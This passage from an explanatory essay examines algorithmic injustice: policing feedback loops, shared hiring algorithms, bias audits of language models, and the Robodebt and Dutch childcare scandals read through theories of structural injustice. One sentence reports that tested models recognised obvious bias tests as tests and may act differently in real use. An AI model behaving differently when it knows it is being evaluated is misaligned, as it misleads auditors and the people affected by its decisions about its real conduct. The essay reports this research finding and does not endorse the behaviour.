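| After round 3 | 96 and 64 (60%) | 276 and 160 (63%) |
| Long run | 60% on average | 64% |

The proportional rule preserves the old imbalance, and the hotspot rule makes it somewhat worse. Under both, the police collect more and more records that appear to confirm the imbalance. The figures for the proportional rule are averages. In the full model, chance also affects which patrols find something, and Ensign and colleagues show that the split eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the police start with few records, a week of unusually many finds in one district can influence where they patrol for years.

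A small real difference in crime makes the proportional rule fail much worse. Suppose patrols find a crime 11% of the time in one district and 10% of the time in the other. Sending 52% of patrols to the first district would match the crime rates. But if patrols start evenly split, they record 11 crimes in the first district for every 10 in the second. The first district then gets slightly more than half of the patrols, which find still more crime there, and nothing corrects the split. In the long run, the model sends every patrol to the first district.

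People call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports weaken the loop, but in the model these reports do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of what patrols find. If police go to North 90% of the time and to South 10% of the time, they would discard 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in North and 10% of those in South. Areas with equal crime then have equal records, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. This worked reasonably well in simulations with PredPol's algorithm. But the correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and it will not be enough if they search people more readily in North.

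This evidence is all about models of policing. The Markup (2021), a news site, pointed out that the Oakland study used no predictions PredPol had made for a police force, and that there were few independent reviews because vendors had not released their data. The study also assumed that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledged in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). The loop is a real mathematical problem, but we cannot tell from these studies how strong it is in an actual city. It also arises outside policing. For example, an employer who uses a hiring program learns how the people the program recommended perform at work, but nothing about the people it rejected.

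### One screen, many employers

Firm after firm rejected Kyle Behm's job applications. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected signs of his mental health condition, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). A widely used algorithm can keep someone out of many companies, where a prejudiced manager could keep them out of only one. Researchers call this reliance on a shared algorithm algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing identical crops, which a single disease can destroy.

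The best data on what happens when many employers use the same hiring software come from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than one would expect if each decision were independent of the others. In an earlier experiment, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. The pattern of rejections there was close to what independent decisions would produce.

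The comparison is imperfect because Kline's team made its fictitious applicants about equally attractive, while real applicants differ, and some of the repeated rejections may reflect those differences. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every position. But applicants would need to apply for about 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

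The averages also hid racial gaps. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people, a difference too small to cause concern under US guidelines. But about 11% of individual positions had a gap against Black applicants large enough to invite scrutiny, even though the company had tried to remove bias from every model. About a quarter of Black people's applications went to these positions.

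An applicant whom every screen rejects may still get a job. If all employers rank applicants identically, the favourites receive many offers but can accept only one, so the other employers must move down the list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore examines who ends up with a job. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a theoretical result that a shared algorithm can make employers worse off and applicants better off on average. This average gain does little for applicants at the bottom of every list, which is a particular concern if they were ranked there wrongly.

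Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read job applications. Researchers usually test these models with identical résumés under different names, and they have found bias in both directions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications. The only model from 2023 selected applicants with typically white names for callbacks 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Similarly, the oldest model favoured men, while most newer ones favoured women.

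Other tests have found the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions salaries that were about 1% to 3% higher on average. Part of the gap came from names, titles and pronouns, and part from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Their review of earlier work includes two 2025 studies with conflicting results. In one, a model scored women higher but Black men lower. In the other, models given realistic hiring instructions favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

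Some of these disagreements may arise because the researchers asked different questions. A model could recommend women for interviews more often than men and still suggest paying them less. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), stereotypically masculine wording in job advertisements lowered female candidates' scores. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no reliable demographic gap in any of its 36 planned comparisons. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait. The models also recognised the more obvious tests as tests, so they may behave differently in real use.

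A model trained on the writings of a prejudiced society therefore does not necessarily repeat its prejudices. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training by developers reversed the older bias. But that training may also make models more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for a job. The share of cases in which at least nine of the ten models usually passed over the same applicant rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards.

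Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But after post-training, the models shut out 20.1% of older applicants in this way, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. An older worker who meets a prejudiced recruiter today may find a fairer one at the next company, but that becomes less likely if most companies use models with the same preference. The models were fairly small and judged short, artificial profiles, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real hiring. The danger of shared mistakes is probably more general, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that models tend to make the same errors.

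### Nobody to make an exception

An employee who applies a rule can sometimes tell that it does not fit the person at the counter. Software has only the information its designers chose to give it, so a person has to notice the unusual cases, and organisations often buy software to save that person's time. Each position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that employers were unlikely to consider anyone the software had turned down. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of illness or a poor internet connection could carry the same results from one application to the next.

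A right of appeal helps only if people know there is a decision to challenge. In 2013 a police commander in Chicago visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit more crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. An analysis of arrest data and location had put him on a list of about 400 people who might become involved in violence. Nobody had charged him with anything, so he had no trial where he could dispute being on the list.

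AI systems also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Residents could once expect a police chief to explain why patrols kept coming to their street. Lum and Isaac worry that a chief can now point to software that few people understand and that its sellers describe as scientific and race-neutral. Mistakes may then last longer, because if people cannot appeal, or give up trying, the organisation records their cases as correct decisions and sees no reason to doubt its system. Well-known examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which governments demanded money that many people did not owe.

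This harm is difficult to measure, partly because unchallenged mistakes leave no trace. Human discretion can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges responded differently to the same risk scores, in ways that favoured white defendants. But when a technical fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, staff were less likely to follow them, whereas an office without such staff would have acted on them.

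### Fewer mistakes per file, more people accused

People who say that AI accelerates injustice may mean that it makes each decision less fair, or that it increases the number of unfair decisions. A hypothetical welfare office shows the difference. Its staff used to check 500 files a year by hand from each of two groups. The office then bought software that checks 10,000 files from each group.

| | By hand | With software |
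|---|---|---|
| Files checked in each group | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly accused in group A | 8%, or 40 people | 7%, or 700 people |
| Wrongly accused in group B | 12%, or 60 people | 9%, or 900 people |
| Gap between the rates | 4 points | 2 points |
| Additional people wrongly accused in group B | 20 | 200 |

The software has a lower error rate for both groups than the office had before, and it has halved the gap between them. But the office now checks many more files, so it accuses 900 innocent members of group B each year, up from 60. A bias audit that compared error rates would find an improvement and miss the rise in false accusations.

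The director and the lawyer use different baselines. The director compares the software with staff who check the same 10,000 files. Staff would have wrongly accused 1,200 people in group B and 800 in group A, so the software spares 400 people. The lawyer compares the software with what the office did before. The office could never have afforded to check 20,000 files by hand, so it would have left most of those people alone.

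Even the claim that the gap has halved depends on who is counted. Suppose each group has 10,000 members with one file each. Under the old system, a member of group B had a 0.6% chance of being wrongly accused each year, and a member of group A had a 0.4% chance. With the software, the chances are 9% and 7%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2 among people whose files the office checks, but it has grown from 0.2 points to 2 among all members of the two groups. To keep the number of wrongful accusations in group B at 60, the software would have needed an error rate of 0.6% for that group.

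This doesn't prove that the office should stop, because the extra checks may uncover a great deal of real fraud. In a health program, extra checks might find thousands of people who need help. But whether a system has reduced harm depends on how many decisions it makes as well as how good they are. The Colorado teams improved their decisions without investigating more families, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had.

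### Is the old process a fair comparison?

Defenders of algorithms complain that critics often don't consider what would have happened without the algorithm, and some of the most famous studies are open to this objection. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital software with better software. They did not measure whom doctors would have chosen without any scores, so their study cannot show that the software made care less equal than before. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts had long used similar police data, often with discriminatory results. Their main comparison shows that PredPol's algorithm would have continued Oakland's existing pattern of policing. Only their simulation of feedback suggests that it would have made the pattern worse.

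Human recruiters are already biased. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on a real recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens. In Kline's experiment, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had either no clear gap or a smaller one in the opposite direction. A person could reasonably prefer those models to the average recruiter if racial bias in callbacks were their only concern, but might not if they also worried about age bias or about every employer making the same mistake.

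Critics answer that the baseline is unjust. Oakland's arrest records and the unequal spending on Black patients were problems before the software existed, and a system can improve on them while still treating people badly. A person whom the welfare office wrongly accuses has the same grievance whether the error rate is 12% or 9%. The comparison also makes the software look better than it should if nobody considers other ways to improve the old process.

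Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A baseline is essential for predicting what would happen if an organisation switched its system off, but it cannot settle whether the organisation owes people something better than either process. The invented office, for example, could have used its new software on only the original 500 files from each group. At the same error rates, it would have wrongly accused 45 people in group B and 35 in group A, fewer than under either of the other arrangements. The software's other 1,520 wrongful accusations resulted from the managers' decision to check twenty times as many files.

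## Are the harms defects of social structure or purposeful acts?

The managers of that invented welfare office could say in their defense that ministers wanted less fraud, that the budget covered software but no extra staff, and that the software made fewer mistakes per file than people did. None of them wanted to accuse 900 innocent members of group B. On this account, the accusations result from a system in which everybody does an ordinary job. But if the managers saw the results and carried on, they accepted them.

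Researchers who agree that algorithms often hurt disadvantaged people disagree about the cause. Some attribute the harm to rules and habits that nobody controls, while others attribute it to organisations that could stop it but profit from letting it continue.

### Sandy and the missing culprit

The best-known example of structural injustice is the fictional case of Sandy, a mother of two, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) by the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. A property developer buys the building where Sandy rents, and she has to leave. She can't afford a flat near the shopping mall where she works, so she finds one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. She and her children may soon be homeless.

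Young thought Sandy suffered an injustice and not just bad luck, even though everyone Sandy dealt with may have treated her decently and obeyed the law. Sandy's old landlord, for example, may have sold the building because he could no longer afford to maintain it. Young's reason was that the ordinary workings of housing, wages and transport leave many people in Sandy's position at risk of homelessness while others profit.

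The usual way to respond to an injustice is to find out who caused it and blame, punish or sue them. Young called this the liability model and thought it right for a landlord who cheats a tenant. It fails for Sandy, because thousands of people contributed to her situation and nobody can work out which of them caused which part. Young therefore proposed a second kind of responsibility, under which everyone whose actions help to keep an unjust process going should join with others to change it. People have much freedom in deciding how, and having the responsibility does not make them guilty. Young also wanted to avoid blame because it divides people who need to act together.

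Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, apply this account to software. For example, the hospital program that used spending to represent health need could disadvantage Black patients without a racist programmer. They find that social structure influences the whole process of making an AI system. Research is expensive, so rich companies largely decide which problems it addresses. Labels such as "creditworthiness" turn disputed ideas into fixed categories. A product can also do harm because of where people use it. If police install cameras that read number plates on main roads in areas where more Black Americans live, the cameras will falsely match more Black drivers, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

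They also separate the causes that started a disadvantage from those that maintain it. American segregation laws are gone, but the poverty and stereotypes they helped create still affect the data. A developer may be able to do something about the data, though not about the laws.

To explain how someone can be responsible without being to blame, Himmelreich and Lim imagine a person who accidentally spills water on your laptop. The person was not careless and deserves no blame, but may still have to pay for the repair. Similarly, a developer who never meant to disadvantage anyone may have to fix the product. Himmelreich and Lim add that people with more power may have heavier responsibilities, and that some may deserve blame as well.

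### Harm that pays

Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) grew out of her Google search for "black girls", which returned pornography as the first results. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022), the software predicts that users want to see this because people post material online that associates Black people with pornography. Young could have accepted that explanation as it stands, since it attributes the harm only to the actions of millions of internet users.

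Noble goes further and holds Google responsible. Google makes its money from advertising, so in Noble's view its rankings serve commercial interests, while the public trusts them as if a librarian had chosen the results. Google could also change them. By 2012 pornography no longer came first in a search for "black girls", although it still did in searches for some other groups of non-white women. Noble concludes that such results are part of how the commercial web works and that calling them glitches is misleading.

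In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. The phrase describes technology that reproduces old inequalities while appearing more objective than the prejudiced people who came before. Benjamin argues that this apparent neutrality is part of the harm because it makes the results harder to challenge.

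Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, makes the economic argument in its most general form. A few large companies own the most powerful hardware, fund much of the research and lobby the governments that might regulate them. They care about a just society only as far as it is more profitable than the present one. This may explain why companies are slow to fix products that sell well, but it explains less about governments, which have built some of the most harmful systems themselves.

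### What each account says about intent

Young claimed that a severe injustice can arise without anyone intending it, though not that everyone involved is innocent. A nasty landlord or a bad housing policy may be part of Sandy's story, but their faults would not explain all of it. Himmelreich and Lim likewise accept that intentional racism exists, and say it is relatively easy to see what is wrong with it.

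Benjamin describes three ways in which technology can deepen racial inequality. Designers may set out to reinforce a hierarchy, they may ignore social divisions and so copy them, or they may try to remove bias but make inequality worse. Only the first requires an intention to harm. Noble stresses that the people who write the formulas have their own values, and that some are openly prejudiced. But her argument about Google would hold even if no engineer there were prejudiced, because it depends on what the company sells and what it chooses to fix.

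The two camps are therefore closer than the words "structural" and "purposeful" suggest. Neither attributes most of the harm to hateful programmers, but they differ over why it lasts. Young pointed to routines that no participant can change alone, while Noble and Benjamin point to organisations that have the power to change their products and reasons not to. A structural account can still find fault with what people do. In the structural theories of racism that Kassam and Marino describe, the test of an action is whether it strengthens or weakens an existing racial hierarchy, so an engineer's work can be open to complaint whatever the engineer intended.

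### Harms and wrongs

Part of the argument is about what counts as a wrong. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines harm. They borrow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong, which is unjust treatment through a morally indefensible act or omission, often one that violates a right.

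Harm and wrongdoing can occur separately. Suppose a company has good grounds for laying off staff, and its software justifiably selects one employee. Losing her income harms her, but nobody has wronged her. If a company's hiring program instead rejects a man because of his race, on the day he accepts a job he wanted more, the company has wronged him even though he loses nothing he cared about.

Most disputed cases involve both structural defects and purposeful acts. Diberardino and colleagues worry that researchers who speak only of harm understate what companies owe the people affected, because wronging someone usually creates a stronger duty to put things right. As an example, they say that the hospital software wronged even the white patients who gained places from it, because it treated them unjustly too. It seems more natural to say that those patients benefited from a wrong to others.

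Sandy is plainly harmed, but Young's critics dispute whether anyone wrongs her. Young held that she suffers a wrong with no wrongdoer. A person rejected by an algorithm could be in the same position, or could be the victim of a company that knew what it was doing. Which it is depends on what the people in charge knew and could have done.

### McKeown's three types

In Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), a collection of essays by political philosophers, Maeve McKeown argues that Young paid too little attention to power. Sandy and her landlord both act within a housing market that neither of them designed, but the landlord has the power to evict her, and courts and police support his position. He also gains from high rents, so he has a reason to defend the current rules.

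McKeown concludes that Sandy's situation is less inevitable than Young's account suggests. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who found that in American housing courts about 90% of landlords have a lawyer and 90% of tenants do not. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. If governments know this and do not pay for lawyers, people lose homes they could have kept.

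On this basis, McKeown divides structural injustice into three types:

- **Pure.** The injustice is unintended and unforeseeable, and no agent is able to remedy it. Only a change of the whole social structure would help.
- **Avoidable.** People can foresee the injustice, and some agents are able to remedy it but fail to do so. Housing deprivation is McKeown's example.
- **Deliberate.** Powerful agents could remedy the injustice but keep it going because they benefit. McKeown's example is sweatshop labour, which clothing companies perpetuate through lobbying and weak standards that they write themselves.

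McKeown doubts that any pure cases exist. Climate change comes closest, but even there, states and companies could do much more than they do. Young wanted everyone to share responsibility without blame, but McKeown thinks agents who could relieve an injustice and don't, or who actively maintain it, bear moral responsibility and may deserve blame.

These definitions can be turned into four questions to ask about an algorithmic decision system:

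| Question | Evidence to look for | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresight:** could this agent have foreseen the harm? | Test results, complaints, legal advice | If nobody could foresee or remedy it, the case is pure. |
| **Capacity:** could this agent remedy it? | Authority to change the system or switch it off | If yes, and the agent could foresee the harm but did nothing, the case is at least avoidable. |
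| **Benefit:** does this agent gain from the harm continuing? | Savings, sales, political credit | If no, the case remains avoidable. |
| **Upkeep:** does this agent act to keep it going for that reason? | Concealed warnings, misleading statements, lobbying | If yes, the case is deliberate. |

The questions have to be asked separately for each agent, and again whenever that agent learns something new. A call-centre worker may know about a harm but be unable to stop it, while the minister who could stop it may not know about it. The three types also leave out some harms, such as one that everyone can foresee but nobody can remedy, or one that an official keeps going out of fear, without gaining from it.

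### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. The software used no machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the reported figure was right or repay money.

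Suppose a cook earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The cook's $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would attribute $1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and wrongly conclude that the cook hid $13,000 of income. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people who need benefits lack. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

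Two official inquiries established much of what happened inside the government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and referred six people to a new anti-corruption body. That body's findings appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which also supplies most of this timeline:

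| When | What officials knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Department of Social Services had internal legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. | The Department of Human Services continued to develop the scheme. |
| March 2015 | Mark Withnell, a senior official in human services, knew about both the averaging and the legal problem, the Royal Commission found. | A cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither. |
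| End of 2016 | Public critics had pointed to inaccurate debts and suggested that the method was unlawful. | The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. |
| Early 2017 | Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in social services, knew about the 2014 advice, the Royal Commission found. | Wilson misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the scheme was lawful. It resumed. |
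| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. | In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, Withnell in 2015 and Wilson in 2017. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They included Scott Morrison, the minister who authorised the scheme's development, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the human services department.

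The Royal Commission had been harsher on Campbell, concluding that she knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the expected savings depended on averaging (InQueensland, 2023). The two results are compatible, since a person can fail to speak up without meeting a legal definition of corruption. But they show how much a label such as "deliberate" depends on the standard applied.

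The government clearly could have foreseen the harm and stopped it. Lawyers had warned about the method, anyone could have checked the arithmetic, and the government did eventually stop. It also stood to benefit. In the preface to the commission's report, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes criticised the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. Misleading the Ombudsman was a way of maintaining the scheme, because an accurate answer might have ended it more than two years earlier.

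Robodebt therefore started as at least an avoidable injustice, and by 2017 some officials were maintaining it deliberately. Their deception also limited the cabinet committee and the Ombudsman, which had the power to stop or expose the scheme but lacked information that the officials had. Someone who looked only at the cabinet committee might see honest people making a mistake.

Social structure still explains part of what happened. Averaging did the most damage to people with irregular work, who often had few old payslips and little money for a lawyer. Budget rules rewarded a department for promising savings, and suspicion of welfare recipients made large debts seem plausible. These conditions help explain why the scheme appealed to the government and why its victims struggled to challenge it, but not why an official gave the Ombudsman a false account.

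### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years it treated thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded that they repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

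The committee held several institutions responsible. Parliament had passed a law that left little room for individual circumstances, ministers had pressed for a hard line on fraud, tax officials had pursued whole groups of parents at once, and the administrative courts had upheld the demands. The highest of these courts relaxed its strict reading of the law only in October 2019. Each institution could blame another, since an official could say that the courts required full repayment, and a judge could say that parliament had written the law that way. This is close to what Young had in mind, although the institutions involved were few and powerful.

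From 2017 at the latest, however, the injustice was avoidable, because the tax authority could no longer claim ignorance. In March of that year one of its own legal advisers concluded in a memo that it had acted reprehensibly towards a group of parents whose allowances it had stopped, and recommended compensation. In August the National Ombudsman investigated the same group's treatment and also called for compensation. More than two years passed before the first parents received any.

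It is harder to say whether the harm was also deliberate. Politicians had demanded toughness after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian residents who fraudulently claimed Dutch allowances, so ministers could gain by appearing strict, and officials risked embarrassment if they admitted a mistake. These pressures gave them motives to ignore warnings, but don't show that anyone wanted to ruin honest families or continued the repayment demands because the families' ruin was useful.

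One part of the scandal was more clearly deliberate. The tax authority used a computer model to select risky applications for checks, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the model had used the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The regulator called this unlawful and discriminatory. Somebody had put nationality into the model directly, whereas in Amsterdam's Smart Check it may have entered through a hidden correlation.

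### When a harm becomes known

In both scandals, continuing the same practice became more blameworthy as warnings accumulated. The hospital software is a milder case. At first, its developer could perhaps claim that it had not foreseen the bias, and after learning of it, the developer helped correct the software. Knowingly selling the biased version unchanged would have been an avoidable injustice, and hiding the finding to protect sales would have made it a deliberate one.

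Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, describes a similar shift in her own essay. For a long time nobody could have known that burning fuel was changing the climate. Once scientists showed the connection, people came to see some of their actions as morally questionable, and governments turned some of those judgments into law. Browne thinks analysing very large datasets may similarly reveal other consequences of ordinary behaviour. But an organisation that hands a task to a neural network whose workings nobody understands may make its own contribution harder to trace.

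If companies are blamed for the harms they know about, they may prefer not to test their products. McKeown's wording offers some protection against this, because it requires an avoidable injustice to be foreseeable but doesn't require anyone to have foreseen it. Biased hiring software is now a familiar problem and a basic test is fairly cheap, so an employer who never looks for bias can hardly say that nobody could have expected it.

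### Can anyone trace a structural injustice?

McKeown classifies structural injustices on the assumption that we can often identify the agents who keep them going. Browne disagrees, and argues that the defining feature of structural injustice is that we cannot trace it to particular people or institutions. A harm that we can trace is a matter of ordinary legal or moral fault, even if many people contributed to it. On this view, the false account the Ombudsman received was not structural, but the conditions that made people on irregular wages vulnerable were.

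The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni tests this idea with a torture machine connected to 50 million light switches. Each switch adds an imperceptible amount of current, but together they cause agony. If people know this and keep switching on their lights when they could organise to rewire the network, Sangiovanni thinks they are at fault, however small their contributions. Browne objects that the example is too simple because we know which switches power the machine, while nobody knows which rents, purchases and planning decisions contribute to Sandy's situation.

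Algorithms often resemble the switches more than the housing market, because developers choose a target, a threshold and a set of records, and each choice may leave a trace. The closest case to Browne's untraceable harm is probably when many employers reject the same applicant because they all bought the same screening software. No employer decided to shut the applicant out of the whole market, and none can see what the others decided, but the vendor can, as the pymetrics records showed.

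Some harms will remain impossible to blame on anyone. For example, no list of culprits explains why a hospital's records understate the illnesses of people who rarely saw a doctor. Browne usefully argues that we should try to correct such harms without waiting to find a culprit. This does not mean we should stop looking for one, and Browne does not suggest it.

### Does "structural" excuse the powerful?

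Young asks everyone to help address injustice and blames nobody. Her account can therefore seem to support a company that responds to accusations of bias by saying its software merely reflects a biased society. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought Young was wrong to blame nobody. In her view, someone who has a responsibility to act against an injustice and lets the time for acting pass deserves some blame.

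Browne answers with the example of Rosa, who rents a family home within reach of her job in London. By paying rent, Rosa contributes slightly to a market that leaves other people homeless, and she is distantly connected to thousands of other injustices. If she were guilty of every injustice she did not fight, she could never do enough, and blame would lose its meaning. Browne therefore sees Rosa's responsibility as imperfect, meaning that she should take it seriously but can choose where she is able to make a difference.

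That argument defends Rosa better than it defends a software company. A vendor with one product and a report about its errors knows of a particular harm and employs the people who could reduce it. It does not face 20,000 competing causes. Young's reasons for withholding blame apply less to agents with more power and information. Himmelreich and Lim allow for this, and McKeown insists on it.

The opposite mistake is to infer intent from profit. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, recalls the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. Some people benefit from an arrangement they neither made nor control. An applicant who gets a job because biased software rejected a better candidate has benefited, but only by luck. Calling a harm deliberate on the part of a vendor or a government department requires evidence of what it did to preserve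 the harm.

### What counts as intending a harm?

Bufacchi mainly objects that McKeown's three types of injustice depend on intention, but McKeown never explains what intention is. A pure injustice is unintended, an avoidable one is unintended but foreseeable, and a deliberate one is intended. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between. On a view that many associate with Donald Davidson, people act intentionally when they act for a reason. Michael Bratman distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. Someone who foresees a bad side effect and goes ahead anyway brings it about intentionally, even though they did not aim at it.

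Suppose a Robodebt official wants savings, knows that averaging will produce many false debts, and regrets this but proceeds. McKeown's definition of deliberate injustice requires that agents intend the unjust outcome because they benefit from it. Read strictly, it does not cover this official, who would have preferred savings from accurate debts. On Bratman's view, the official harmed people intentionally. If purposeful harm includes harm that an agent knowingly keeps in place for gain, the official's regret makes no difference. That broader reading seems right for organisations, which seldom want anyone to suffer but often accept suffering to get something else they want.

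It also makes evidence easier to gather. Inquiries can establish which memo an official received, what the official told colleagues afterwards and whether the scheme continued, but seldom what the official secretly wanted. Proving intent in court is a separate and usually harder task.

Bufacchi's deeper worry is that McKeown's deliberate type may defeat the purpose of talking about structures. The idea of structural injustice was supposed to shift attention from individual wrongdoers to the circumstances in which people act. If the idea includes intention, it may become ordinary personal injustice under a new name. The Dutch case suggests that this need not happen. Investigators can ask both who ignored the 2017 memo and why the law, the courts and the politics of fraud made it so easy to ignore.

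### Does calling a system biased assume too much?

Both accounts assume that the unequal results are unjust, but *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* challenges this assumption. When an activist or a regulator calls an algorithm biased, they usually mean that somebody ought to fix it or stop using it, and they are trying to make that happen. The paper argues that such a demand is authoritarian if people could reasonably disagree with it. It also argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong, and that a reasonable person can reject either assumption.

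Its main example is a program that examines images of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases. The program detects 97% among members of an ethnic minority and 100% among everyone else. Both groups are better off with the program, but their detection rates now differ. A strict egalitarian would object. Someone who cares most about the worst-off might welcome the program and ask for further improvement, and someone who thinks that justice requires only a decent minimum might see nothing wrong. According to the paper, nobody should publicly condemn this program as biased. If it detected only 89% of cases among the minority, however, it would give them worse care than they had before and would be unjust under every reasonable theory of justice.

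The second assumption is also open to doubt. The paper points out that the singer Taylor Swift probably benefits from prejudice against performers who look different, so her ticket sales add to an unjust inequality. Hardly anyone would say she does wrong by selling tickets. A clinic that uses the eye program may be in a similar position if the minority attends screenings less often because of insecure work and discrimination by employers.

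The paper's warning against treating every gap as proof of wrongdoing is useful, but its standard is strict. People may publicly call something biased only if it violates even the least demanding reasonable theory of justice, a rule many egalitarians would not accept. Critics may still report the gap between 97% and 100%, explain why it matters to them and ask for a better program.

The paper's standard would not have excused the two governments. A libertarian who sees nothing wrong with inequality still objects when the state forces people to pay money they do not owe. The false debts in Australia were unjust whether or not they fell more heavily on the poor. Once officials had read the warnings, they could not blame the harm on social structure alone.

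## How does the framing change the remedies people consider?

An official who blames a harm on social structure also suggests who should deal with it. Once the framing of a harm includes a cause and somebody responsible for it, people think mainly of remedies that person or organisation could carry out.

The University of Southern California used software to watch students taking exams at home and flag possible cheating. A university task force confirmed that the software made more errors with dark-skinned students than with light-skinned ones. Mike Ananny, a communication scholar on the task force, later asked where exactly the error was. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, summarises the possible answers. If the error was in the data or the model, the vendor should retrain the software. But the software also relied on every student having a quiet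 room without distractions, which retraining would not provide. Teachers who accepted the flags without question were partly at fault too. So was a university that had relied for years on large classes and minimal labour, which made automated supervision attractive.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the university could have acted on each. Retraining would have required the least from the university, because the vendor would do the work.

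### Experiments on news and responsibility

In the 1980s the American political scientist Shanto Iyengar began testing whether television news affects whom viewers hold responsible for a problem. He called a report episodic if it was about a particular person or event, and thematic if it was about general conditions. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), people from Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. Iyengar distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. A viewer might think a man lost his job through his own fault and still want the government to help him.

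In the experiments on poverty, the episodic reports showed a poor person or family, and the thematic ones showed no individuals. Viewers of the thematic reports tended to blame the economy or failed government programs, while viewers of the episodic ones were more inclined to blame the poor. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on episodes hides the connection between national problems and political leaders' actions. If he was right, interviews with people who had lost their jobs protected President Reagan from blame, even though Reagan once complained that the networks kept interviewing "some fellow out in South Succotash."

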